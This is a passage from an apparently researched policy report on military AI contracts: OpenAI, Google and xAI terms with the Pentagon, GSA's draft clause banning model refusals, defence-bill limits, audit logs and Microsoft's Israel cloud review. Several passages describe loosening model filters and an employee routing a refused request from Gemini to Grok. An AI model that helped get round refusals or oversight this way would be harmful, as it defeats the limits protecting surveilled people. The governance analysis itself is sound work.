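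The contract would give the people under surveillance no remedy. Ending it would not delete what the Department had already collected. OpenAI generally could not assert those people's Fourth Amendment rights in court, as Tillipman explains, although it could complain that the Department had broken its promise to OpenAI. The people themselves could sue the government, but they would first have to show that it had watched them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their messages.

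### The charge of "safety theater"

In a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 Anthropic employees, Dario Amodei called OpenAI's deal "80% safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He meant that most of the safeguards would reassure people without constraining the Department. The memo leaked, and Fortune (2026) reported that its attack on Altman's statements as "straight up lies" drew criticism even from people who had sympathised with Anthropic. Amodei apologised. He had written the memo within hours of losing his company's government business to a rival, before OpenAI added the March sentences on surveillance, and the 80% was not a measured figure.

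OpenAI says its red lines are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. It wrote that other companies had reduced their models' guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies, while it had kept its safety stack. The Northern District of California's findings in August support the criticism of Anthropic, whose limit on military work was "purely contractual". The findings also contradict Zvi's earlier claims in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests and engineers who could monitor queries. No court has examined OpenAI's controls in the same way, so OpenAI's description of them could also prove too optimistic.

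Outside reviewers have mostly sided with Amodei on the substance. Transformer concluded that nobody could be confident that OpenAI can or will prevent mass surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, which drew on readers' research into national security law, found little evidence that the contract adds meaningful restrictions on the Department beyond existing law. Tillipman was more favourable. She thought that if OpenAI really has full discretion over a cloud-only system, its practical leverage comes from that system rather than the contract.

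Cloud-only deployment does keep OpenAI's models from running on a drone whose communications are jammed, so "theater" is too harsh a word for it. The word is a fairer description of OpenAI's claim that it can independently verify that no mass surveillance takes place, because OpenAI has not shown that it can see the facts it would need to check.

### Evidence since March

Nobody has published a case in which OpenAI's controls blocked or detected a forbidden military use, or one in which they failed. OpenAI reports banned accounts on its ordinary service but has released no comparable figures for the Department.

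The contract papers that the government released in September confirm that the engineers' role is in writing. The same amendment has a "System Oversight" section, which is blacked out but could explain who reads the logs and who can halt the system. The Intercept found no such section in the papers released for Google and xAI, but the government had not yet produced those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may contain one.

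Congress has had little more information. By July, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked twice for details of the Department's AI contracts. She wrote that the Department had disclosed nothing of substance except that the contracts permit all "lawful operational use", and she asked whether OpenAI's terms of 1 May matched those of February.

OpenAI's business with the Department has since grown. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported on 31 August that the Pentagon had approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing. Such tests normally check for leaks and intrusions and would not show whether OpenAI could detect a forbidden search.

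On 18 August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* announced a programme to give public oversight bodies training and tools for supervising national security AI. A congressional committee or an inspector general can demand records that a supplier has no right to see, so the programme may do more for verification than OpenAI's own staff can. But these bodies' job is to find illegality, waste and abuse, and a use that crosses OpenAI's red lines may involve none of these.

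## Google, xAI and other suppliers that accepted any lawful use

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse, and Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, published AI principles that listed uses the company would not pursue. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the list included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

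The pledges limited what Google would build or sell, and no customer signed them. They were also easier to apply to a single project like Maven than to a general-purpose model. An army can use Gemini, Google's main family of models, to choose targets, but injuring people is not Gemini's principal purpose. Google could have argued that selling it to an army kept the pledge, although critics would have had a good reply, because the pledge also covered a technology's "implementation".

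Google removed both pledges on 4 February 2025. When asked why, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. Fortune (2025) reports that the post did not mention the pledges. Hassabis and Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. Google's current principles call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights but no longer list forbidden uses.

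### The classified agreement of April 2026

Google signed its agreement for classified work on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement amended an existing Pentagon contract to provide API access, which lets the Pentagon's software send prompts to a model and receive its replies.

Neither side has published the text. Most of what outsiders know about the wording comes from The Information, a technology news site, which relied on one anonymous source, as The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* points out. The Information reported four terms:

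- The Department may use the models for "any lawful government purpose".
- The parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" two purposes: mass surveillance inside the country, and autonomous weapons, a term that here covers target selection. The sentence ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control". PYMNTS gives the fullest quotation of this sentence.
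- Google has no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".
- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The claim that Google's Pentagon contract permits any lawful use is well supported. A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026), and GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes* cites people with knowledge of the deal. The exact wording of the other terms is less well supported. Lawfare warned that any analysis of OpenAI's deal was incomplete without its full text and contract type, and the same is true of Google's.

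### Why "should not" gives Google little to enforce

In a contract, "shall not" normally creates a duty, and violating it is a breach, while "should not" usually expresses an expectation. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchasing, has long defined "shall" as an imperative and "should" as a course to follow unless it is inappropriate in the circumstances. Those definitions may not govern Google's agreement, but lawyers on both sides would have known the difference.

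Charlie Bullock, who had seen real value in OpenAI's March additions on surveillance, thought Google's "not intended for" sentence had no legal weight. He told The Information that the sentence signals that such uses would be unwelcome but does not make them a breach of contract, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The wording might still help Google argue that it was not responsible for a misuse.

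The phrase about human oversight weakens the sentence further. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said that "appropriate" oversight does not necessarily require a person to step in after a target is identified and before the order to fire. It is also unclear whether the phrase applies to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the Department could monitor the whole population and still meet the stated expectation, as long as an official supervised the programme appropriately.

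The sentence covers more than OpenAI's clause in one respect, because it names target selection. It would have covered the use of Claude to suggest targets in the Iran war, whereas OpenAI's clause covers only a model that "independently" directs weapons. However, officers approved the targets, and the Department would call that appropriate oversight.

The no-veto clause would be less of a problem in a contract with firm bans, because a supplier can prohibit a use in advance and still leave every decision within the permitted uses to the military. Anthropic wanted this kind of contract, but Google's reported terms contain no firm bans.

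Suppose the Department uses Gemini to search purchased location records for a million Americans, and Google finds out. Google would have to persuade a court that "should not" creates a duty, that the Department's oversight was inadequate, and that Google's objection was not an attempt to veto a lawful decision. The no-veto clause would not protect an illegal search, but such a search would be illegal even without Google's contract.

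Google could counter that the sentence has some legal effect, because it begins with "the parties agree" and courts prefer to give every term some effect. The sentence might help Google if the company declined to build a custom surveillance tool, and a cautious officer inside the Department could cite it in an internal dispute. Neither use would let Google stop a programme already running.

### What the duty to adjust filters does

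A filter can block a prohibited request even when the contract is vague. OpenAI says it kept full discretion over such controls, but Google reportedly gave the government some power over its filters by agreeing to help change them.

Military users have a legitimate need for such changes. Biddle reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to prioritise targets for drone strikes, but planning strikes is part of an air force's job. Even Anthropic relaxed its restrictions for Claude Gov. Any company that supplies a military has to loosen some filters, and the most important question is who decides how far to loosen them.

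Suppose a filter blocks prompts to match lists of names against phone locations, and the Department complains that this stops it from looking for foreign spies. Google could exempt one counterintelligence team or switch the filter off for everyone on the network. The press reports do not establish whether Google may insist on the narrower change or refuse any change. If it may do neither, the filter will block only what the Department wants blocked. That would still help against a careless or rogue employee, but not against a programme that the Department's leaders had approved.

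Google might learn something from this arrangement, because the Department has to describe a refusal before Google can remove it. If the Department asked Google to stop blocking the tracking of named people, that would be a clear warning, and Anthropic got no such warnings from Claude Gov. But the Department could phrase its requests in general terms, and the warnings would end once Google removed the refusal.

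The duty also makes Google less likely to face the supply chain accusation that the D.C. Circuit later upheld against Anthropic.

### Google's defence and its employees' objections

A Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company supports work such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and fleet maintenance. The spokesperson called it responsible to provide "API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure", on industry-standard terms. Google also said it stood by a "private and public sector consensus" that AI "should not" be used for either of the two purposes named in the contract without appropriate human oversight.

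The emphasis on commercial models is reassuring only if the military gets the same safeguards as other customers, and the reported duty to adjust filters suggests that it may not. The statement about a consensus uses the same "should not" as the contract and does not commit Google to any action if the Department disagrees.

Google has a stronger practical argument. Fortune (2026) notes that rivals had already accepted similar language and that refusing it could bring serious legal and business risks. By April, the government had tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and military contractor. Google could also argue, as Hegseth did, that elected officials should decide how the country fights. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of military AI, partly agrees. She told Biddle it was worrying that private corporations had power over wartime decisions that are "ultimately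 state obligations".

More than 600 Google employees, many of them at DeepMind, had written to Pichai on the day of the signing to ask him to reject all classified work. Otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". That accurately describes what happened to Anthropic's terms on classified networks. Refusing all classified work would guarantee that Google took no part in such uses, but it would also rule out work that few signatories would oppose, such as defending military hospitals from hackers.

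Google's 2025 prototype agreement, like those of the other three AI companies, allows for military briefings on "operational missions and threats", according to The Intercept. The briefings are meant to help the companies develop products, so Google might learn from them what the military wants to do with AI, but they do not replace records of what the military did with it. Google also agreed to lead seminars on "responsible AI" for the Department.

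Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, tried to get better terms before the signing. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he drafted a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who did not use it. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign. After it did, Turner wrote that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", as quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. He also resigned.

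More Google employees resigned later in the year. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a director resigned in June. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, quit in October. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have little knowledge of how the Pentagon used its AI and no power to veto those uses, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the BBC's story. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned the same month. She objected to helping the US and Israeli militaries at all, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), so stricter contract wording would not have resolved her objection.

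None of this has changed the agreement. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. A Google researcher told Fortune that internal protest is harder than it was in 2018 because AI-driven automation is reducing headcounts across the industry.

### The drone contest that Google left

Shortly before it signed, Google withdrew from a Pentagon contest offering $100 million for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. The software would turn a commander's spoken word, such as "left", into digital instructions for the drones. Google's proposal had already been among the successful ones when the company told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was withdrawing. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that, according to internal records, the decision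 followed an ethics review.

Declining work is the easiest limit for a company to enforce, because it needs no monitoring and no cooperation from the customer. It also seems to have done Google little harm, since the Pentagon signed the classified agreement with the company eleven weeks later. Officials may more readily accept a company that quietly declines one project than one that demands a say over every use of its model.

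The contest continued after Google withdrew. OpenAI, Palantir and xAI were among the companies selected, according to Shopifreaks' *Google drops out of $100M Pentagon drone swarm contest after advancing* (2026). Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited its part to translating voice commands and excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection. Anthropic had also submitted a proposal during its dispute with the Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

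Google's decision also may not keep its models out of this work. Under the April agreement, a military programmer with access to Gemini could use it to help write swarm software, as long as the purpose was lawful.

### xAI and the agreements of May

xAI agreed to "all lawful use" of Grok on classified systems by 23 February, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic its deadline. Until then Claude had been the only model available on those systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). No report describes any limit on surveillance or autonomous weapons in xAI's agreement. Attaching the company's public usage policy would add little, because it barely covers either subject.

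On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. The Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run data centres that host other companies' models, NVIDIA is best known for AI processors, and Reflection is a start-up that had not yet publicly released a model.

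| Supplier | Permitted use | Known limits | Text made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | Conditional clauses on weapons and high-stakes decisions; a ban on intentional domestic surveillance | A few paragraphs that OpenAI published, and redacted contract papers |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" (press reports) | "Should not be used for" two purposes without appropriate oversight (press reports) | Redacted papers from the 2025 prototype deal; none from the classified agreement |
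| xAI | "All lawful use" (press reports) | None reported | Redacted papers from the 2025 prototype deal; none from the classified agreement |
| NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | "Lawful operational use" | None reported | The Department's announcement |

It is unclear whether the eight companies accepted identical terms. In July, Warren (2026) asked Hegseth whether they had, and whether the Department had offered any of them narrower language that it had refused to give Anthropic. Such an offer would suggest that the Department objected to Anthropic more than to its limits. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) says she urged Google, SpaceX and the five newer suppliers to publish their contracts in full.

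### What one company's limit is worth when rivals will sell

A customer has to obey a supplier's limits only while using that supplier. If one company forbids analyzing purchased location data and another allows it, the Department can send that work to the second company without breaching either contract.

As an illustration, if each of the four companies with prototype contracts had a 90% chance of insisting on the same limit, and each decided independently, all four would insist only about 66% of the time. In practice their decisions were linked, because each acceptance made it easier for the Department to replace the companies still holding out, which made holding out riskier.

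*Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the Department wanted to avoid depending on a single vendor. This is sensible for any large buyer, since a sole supplier can raise its prices or suffer an outage. Having several vendors also weakens each one's bargaining position. Warren quotes a New York Times report that officials hoped the May deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

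Individual employees can now switch models too. On 31 August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI portal for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). If Gemini refuses a request, an employee can paste it into Grok. The most permissive of the three models therefore largely determines which requests the portal will fulfil.

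But switching suppliers takes time, and the models differ in quality. Axios reported that the Department was still using Anthropic's models in late April, two months after Trump's order. A supplier whose model is better than its rivals' or already built into military software can therefore restrict how the customer uses AI for a while, even if the customer eventually replaces it.

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven kept its own engineers out of the project and may have slowed it, but did not stop the military from getting the technology. Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme. In 2026 the programme helped select targets in Iran using a model from Anthropic.

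The companies could have made it much harder to replace one supplier with another by all refusing the same uses. More than 900 Google employees asked their company to support Anthropic's red lines during the dispute. But competitors who agree on the terms they will offer a customer risk breaking antitrust law. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly refused court-appointed work until the city raised their pay. A joint refusal over surveillance would have a better defence, because the companies would not be seeking higher prices. Each company could also refuse independently, but its rivals might still sign.

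## Government clauses and laws that would override or replace company limits

A government can remove suppliers' limits by putting one standard clause in every contract, instead of negotiating with each company as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for civilian agencies, published a draft of such a clause on 6 March 2026, two days after Anthropic received notice of its designation.

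### The March draft for civilian agencies

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (clause 552.239-7001, 2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. Hegseth had ordered similar wording for military contracts in January.

GSA's draft also covered technical controls. Under it, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the model's developer. GSA did not define "discretionary", but the term most naturally means any rule that the law does not require. On that reading, a company could keep a filter that blocks child abuse images but would have to remove one that blocks the tracking of people without their consent, at least where the tracking was lawful.

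The draft did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The law firm Baker Botts concludes that GSA was targeting the layer around the model, such as filters and the supplier's standing instructions. Anthropic could therefore have had to switch off a classifier that enforced one of its own rules, but not to retrain a Claude model that refused on its own. The draft would have encouraged developers to build their limits into training, and the D.C. Circuit later counted limits built in that way against Anthropic.

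The clause would take precedence over any conflicting usage policy or commercial terms of the contractor or the developer ("this clause controls"). An agency and a contractor could agree to change the licence and the ban on refusals for a particular order, but not the precedence rule.

The draft would also have made breaches harder for developers to detect. Its "eyes off" rule would have let a company's staff read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and the government could have seen a log of each access. Agencies would have received tools to record everything the system did with their data. This is a sensible way to protect veterans' medical files, but it would have left the developer with almost no record of how agencies used its system.

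GSA had a reasonable case, since one rule for every supplier would spare agencies unexpected refusals and arguments about selective enforcement. Baker Botts objects that developers often make a model refuse questions on a subject because they know it is unreliable there. The same draft required truthful answers, so a supplier that removed those refusals to comply with one paragraph might violate another.

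### A small contractor caught between two sets of terms

Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The tool runs on another company's model, which the seller rents on standard terms it accepted with a click. Suppose the VA starts using the tool to decide which disability payments to suspend and nobody checks the results, even though the model developer's usage policy, like Anthropic's, requires a qualified person to review every such recommendation.

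Under the March draft, the VA would not breach its contract with the firm as long as the practice was legal. The White House budget office's rules on high-impact AI would probably require human oversight, but an agency's AI chief can waive them.

But the developer never signed the VA's contract, so its own agreement with the firm still applies. If the developer found out, it could suspend the firm's account, and the tool would stop working. The VA could then hold the firm responsible, because the draft made contractors answer for a developer's compliance with the clause. The firm is unlikely to negotiate a way out, since it is one small customer among many.

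The company might also face a claim under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and a penalty for each false invoice. The budget office has called compliance with its AI procurement rules "material to contract eligibility and payment", and the law firm Baker Botts thinks it chose those words to support such claims. Employees who know of a violation can sue on the government's behalf, and whistleblowers filed 1,297 such cases in fiscal 2025. The risk is real but easy to exaggerate, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that the government cannot make a requirement material just by labelling it so, and a court would also consider what the company knew.

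Companies on GSA's main schedule of pre-negotiated contracts would have had 60 days to accept the clause or lose their place.

### What GSA withdrew in June

GSA published a second draft of its AI contract clause on 17 June, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that GSA removed the broad licence and the ban on refusals.

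The fullest comparison is Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The government's licence now covers only the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order. The clause applies only when a large language model processes government data, and exempts models inside common products such as word processors. GSA wrote separate obligations for the model's developer, its host, the company that configures it and the seller of the finished product, instead of making the contractor responsible for all of them. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, point out that these obligations reach companies that are not party to the main contract.

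In the VA example, the result would now depend on the order. If the order covered only document analysis, the VA would have no licence to let the tool decide payments. If it covered payment decisions, the developer's rule on human review could also apply, because the clause no longer forbids refusals. However, the firm would now have to get the developer to accept the developer's part of the clause, and standard click-through terms may not allow for that.

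The June draft does not protect company limits. An agency can still ask for "any lawful purpose" in an individual order, and a supplier that wants the work may agree. Crowell & Moring mention no change to the precedence rule. If GSA kept the rule, it would have much less to override.

Crowell & Moring attributes the revisions to substantial pushback from industry. Suppliers thus got roughly the concessions from GSA that Anthropic, acting alone, could not get from the Pentagon. They also avoided the antitrust risk of a joint refusal, because competitors may jointly ask the government to change a rule.

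Comments closed on 3 August. GSA could adopt the clause through formal rulemaking or as a deviation from its existing regulations, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026). There is no public sign of a final version, and the June draft does not change Hegseth's order for military contracts.

### Limits in the defence bill for 2027

Congress sets military policy each year through a National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 bill 18 to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. It was the committee's first attempt to regulate military AI and autonomous weapons in this way. The House passed its own bill on 22 July. The full Senate does not seem to have passed the committee's version, since the last step that LegiScan's *National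 Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records is a motion on 27 July to begin considering it.

The table draws mainly on Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which compares the two bills, and on Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

| Subject | Senate committee's bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
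| Autonomous weapons | No lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment"; commanders or operators must be able to supervise, intervene and stop | Orders the Department to update Directive 3000.09, including its rules on human responsibility and intervention |
| AI that suggests targets | Same duty of "ultimate human responsibility"; two risk tiers with matching levels of judgment | Same update must cover systems that "materially influence" decisions to use force |
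| Surveillance inside the US | No military use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals | No ban reported |
| Nuclear weapons | No AI decision to launch or detonate | No ban reported |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No rule reported | No rule reported |
| Failures and incidents | A repository of system failures | A programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities |

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the two bills. Both chambers must pass it and the president must sign it before it becomes law. The committee leaders' announcement did not mention AI, so it does not show whether the Senate limits remain in the text.

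Those limits would matter even where they repeat Directive 3000.09, as the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does, because neither the Department nor Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could remove a rule that Congress had enacted.

The committee also made the standard more precise. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would need a way for people to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The language came largely from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

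Even so, the bill would not ban autonomous weapons. The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's use of them and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Senate text might allow the earlier example, in which a model spends 12 hours choosing which enemy boats to strike, if an officer understood the situation, watched the attacks and could stop them. A drone that kept choosing targets after an enemy jammed its radio link would be harder to justify, because nobody could supervise or stop it.

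The House bill would bring software like Maven, which suggests targets for officers to approve, under the directive, addressing a gap in OpenAI's contract. But the House bill leaves the Department to write the limits, while the Senate committee wrote some itself. Just Security notes that none of the proposals specifies how much time or information an operator needs. An officer who approved hundreds of suggestions in an hour might comply with both bills.

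The Senate's surveillance ban looks broad, but its effect will depend on the exact exceptions. It protects individuals "in the US", so it should cover the foreign students whom OpenAI's contract leaves out. A defence office that used a model to find out which of a million phones had been at a protest would be tracking people in the ordinary sense, even if it had bought the records legally. The Arms Control Association finds the committee's protections less specific than those in rival Democratic bills, and Just Security describes the ban as covering only "certain" surveillance. The ban would also apply only to the military, not to the FBI or the immigration agencies whose contractors Anthropic turned away in 2025.

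Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act contains the same three prohibitions on nuclear launch, domestic surveillance and lethal force without human judgment. It would let the Secretary waive the last one in "extraordinary circumstances", but only if the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of a person doing similar work. The Senate committee dropped the waiver, which makes its ban stricter. But Slotkin's test has the advantage of making reliability, which Amodei and the Pentagon dispute, something that testers can measure. Testers would have to use realistic conditions, since an error rate measured in clear weather is a poor guide to performance in snow. In early trials, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, and only 30% of the time in snowfall, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time.

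The bill from Reed and Coons would instead exempt some weapons that the Secretary finds "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, if people supervise them continuously and Congress does not object after being notified.

None of these prohibitions corresponds to OpenAI's third red line. If the Department let a model choose which employees to investigate, the bills' rules on human responsibility would not apply, because the Department would not be using force.

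### Who should set the limits

The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators in October to put limits in this bill. The best argument for doing so is that a statute binds the Department whichever model it uses, so an officer could not escape a ban by switching from Gemini to Grok. A statute would also narrow existing contracts automatically, because eight suppliers have agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks and a use that Congress prohibits is no longer lawful. None of them would have to reopen its contract or risk being treated as Anthropic was.

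The Department's argument about accountability also supports a statute, since voters can remove a legislator but not Amodei or Altman. If one supplier can refuse to help with surveillance, another could refuse to help a tax agency investigate that supplier's own investors. Only the state can make a commander legally responsible for an attack. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), said Congress was responding to fears that autonomous systems might kill civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain."

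Anthropic's defenders can reply that no such statute is in force. Congress did not produce a negotiated bill until December, and by then the military had used commercial models in a war. Until Congress acts, a supplier's terms may be the only restriction on a legal but dangerous use. A supplier that refuses also leaves the government free to pass a law or buy elsewhere, and its refusal can push legislators to act. Bloomberg Law's headline linked the Senate proposals to "Anthropic Fears", although the Maduro raid and the Iran war would have drawn attention to military AI anyway.

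This is a convincing defence of a company's right to refuse, but a much less convincing case for relying on company terms over the long run, since the Department found eight suppliers willing to accept lawful use. Legal and company limits can also coexist, with Congress setting minimum restrictions and companies free to offer less than the law allows. That arrangement fails only if the government punishes companies for offering less.

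AI companies have the strongest case for a say in how their models are used when the issue is reliability, because they know how their models fail. Their case is weaker on surveillance, because engineers can explain what a model could infer from a million phones, but how much the government should know about the people it governs is a political question. Congress has been slow to answer that question, and the laws it passes can be weak. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, on an earlier defence bill, observed that Congress had neither closed nor endorsed the broad waivers in the Biden administration's rules for national security AI.

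### What outside inspectors could detect

A statute is not much easier to enforce than a contract if nobody outside the Department can tell when officials break it. In June, the Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn declaration that a government version of Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. The public learned this because of a lawsuit against xAI. The declaration did not show how carefully anyone had checked the targets.

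Several proposals would create better records, but each would catch a different kind of problem:

- The Senate's incident repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It could reveal that a model keeps mistaking buses for military trucks. It would not reveal a surveillance programme that worked as planned, because nothing had failed.
- The House's reporting programme would look for incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, such as a flaw that lets an attacker change a model's output. MeriTalk lists it among the bill's technology provisions. It would be of little use against a deliberate breach by the Department itself.
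- Kelly's bill would require the Department to keep records of targeting decisions. Investigators could use them after a disputed strike to find out what the software recommended and what the officer did.
- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses and notice to Congress, which could alert a committee that a programme exists. The Department could delay the notice if immediate disclosure would endanger national security.

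A repository of AI failures might not include the strike on the school in Minab, one of the war's worst errors. Later reporting indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If that is right, the software may have worked correctly. Just Security found that few of the bills require reports on civilian harm or on people relying too much on a machine.

A more direct approach would be to protect the usage logs and open them to congressional committees or to an inspector general, the watchdog inside each large agency. Just Security describes audit logs and reports to Congress in these bills, but no standing right for outsiders to search the logs. The logs would need to record each prompt and output, the user, the data involved and what happened next, and be stored where the office under inspection could not edit them.

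With those records, an inspector could check facts that OpenAI's classifiers cannot detect. For weapons, the inspector could compare the times at which a model produced a target list, an officer approved it and the weapons were fired. An officer who approved 300 targets in ten minutes would have spent an average of two seconds on each. For surveillance, a search of a million phones would stand out by its size, and the inspector could demand the purchase order and the reason for it. For personnel decisions, the inspector could count how often officials departed from the model's recommendation. If they almost never did, the inspector would have reason to read some of the files, though the model might have been right.

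Neither logs nor OpenAI's classifiers would capture what an analyst did on another computer. The Department would have to combine records from all its models to detect a task split between Grok and ChatGPT.

Inspectors also have limited independence. The Secretary can cite national security to block the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating sensitive operations or intelligence, although the inspector must then report this to Congress. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025. Funding is another constraint. The Senate committee assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

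Congressional committees are harder for a president to control, but they have few technical staff, and members of the president's party may not want to investigate. Inspectors and committees also need a rule to apply. If an inspector discovered the search of a million phones today, the inspector could report that the Department had bought the data and identified the protesters, but the Department could answer that no statute forbids it to use AI for that purpose.

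## Cloud contracts with Israel's military and government

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the cloud and AI services it sold to Israel's Ministry of Defense, seven weeks after journalists reported that an intelligence unit was using them for mass surveillance. Google and Amazon sell similar services to the Israeli government under a contract called Project Nimbus. According to leaked documents, that contract does not let them cut the customer off. Most of what the three companies supplied was storage, translation and image analysis, not chatbots, but enforcing their usage rules, like enforcing an AI developer's, depends on whether the supplier can find a breach and whether it may act on one.

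### The review that found no breach

Microsoft's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy and its code of conduct for AI services, bind the Israeli ministry. According to Value the Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to compile, transcribe and translate calls and texts gathered through mass surveillance. The AP saw internal Microsoft data that tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit.

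To review how Israel's Ministry of Defense used its technology, Microsoft examined documents, interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm to check the facts. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It cautioned that it could not see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry runs on other companies' clouds. These limits don't explain why the review missed material on Microsoft's own servers in the Netherlands.

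The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call described that material in a joint investigation published on 6 August. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, traced the project to a meeting in late 2021 between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the commander of Unit 8200. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) summarises the later reporting. Microsoft has confirmed only part of what has been reported.

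| Subject | What Microsoft has stated | What journalists report from leaks and anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands | From 2022, Unit 8200 stored recordings of millions of Palestinian mobile calls a day |
| Volume | No figure | 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, perhaps not all from Unit 8200 |
| AI | The ministry used Azure AI services | The military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted material, and used stored calls to prepare air strikes |
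| Nadella's role | He did not know what kind of data the unit would store | He supported giving the unit its own separate area of Azure |
| Where the data went | Press reports indicated a planned move to a competing cloud | The data left the country soon after the August story, and the unit planned to use Amazon |

### Evidence from bills and emails

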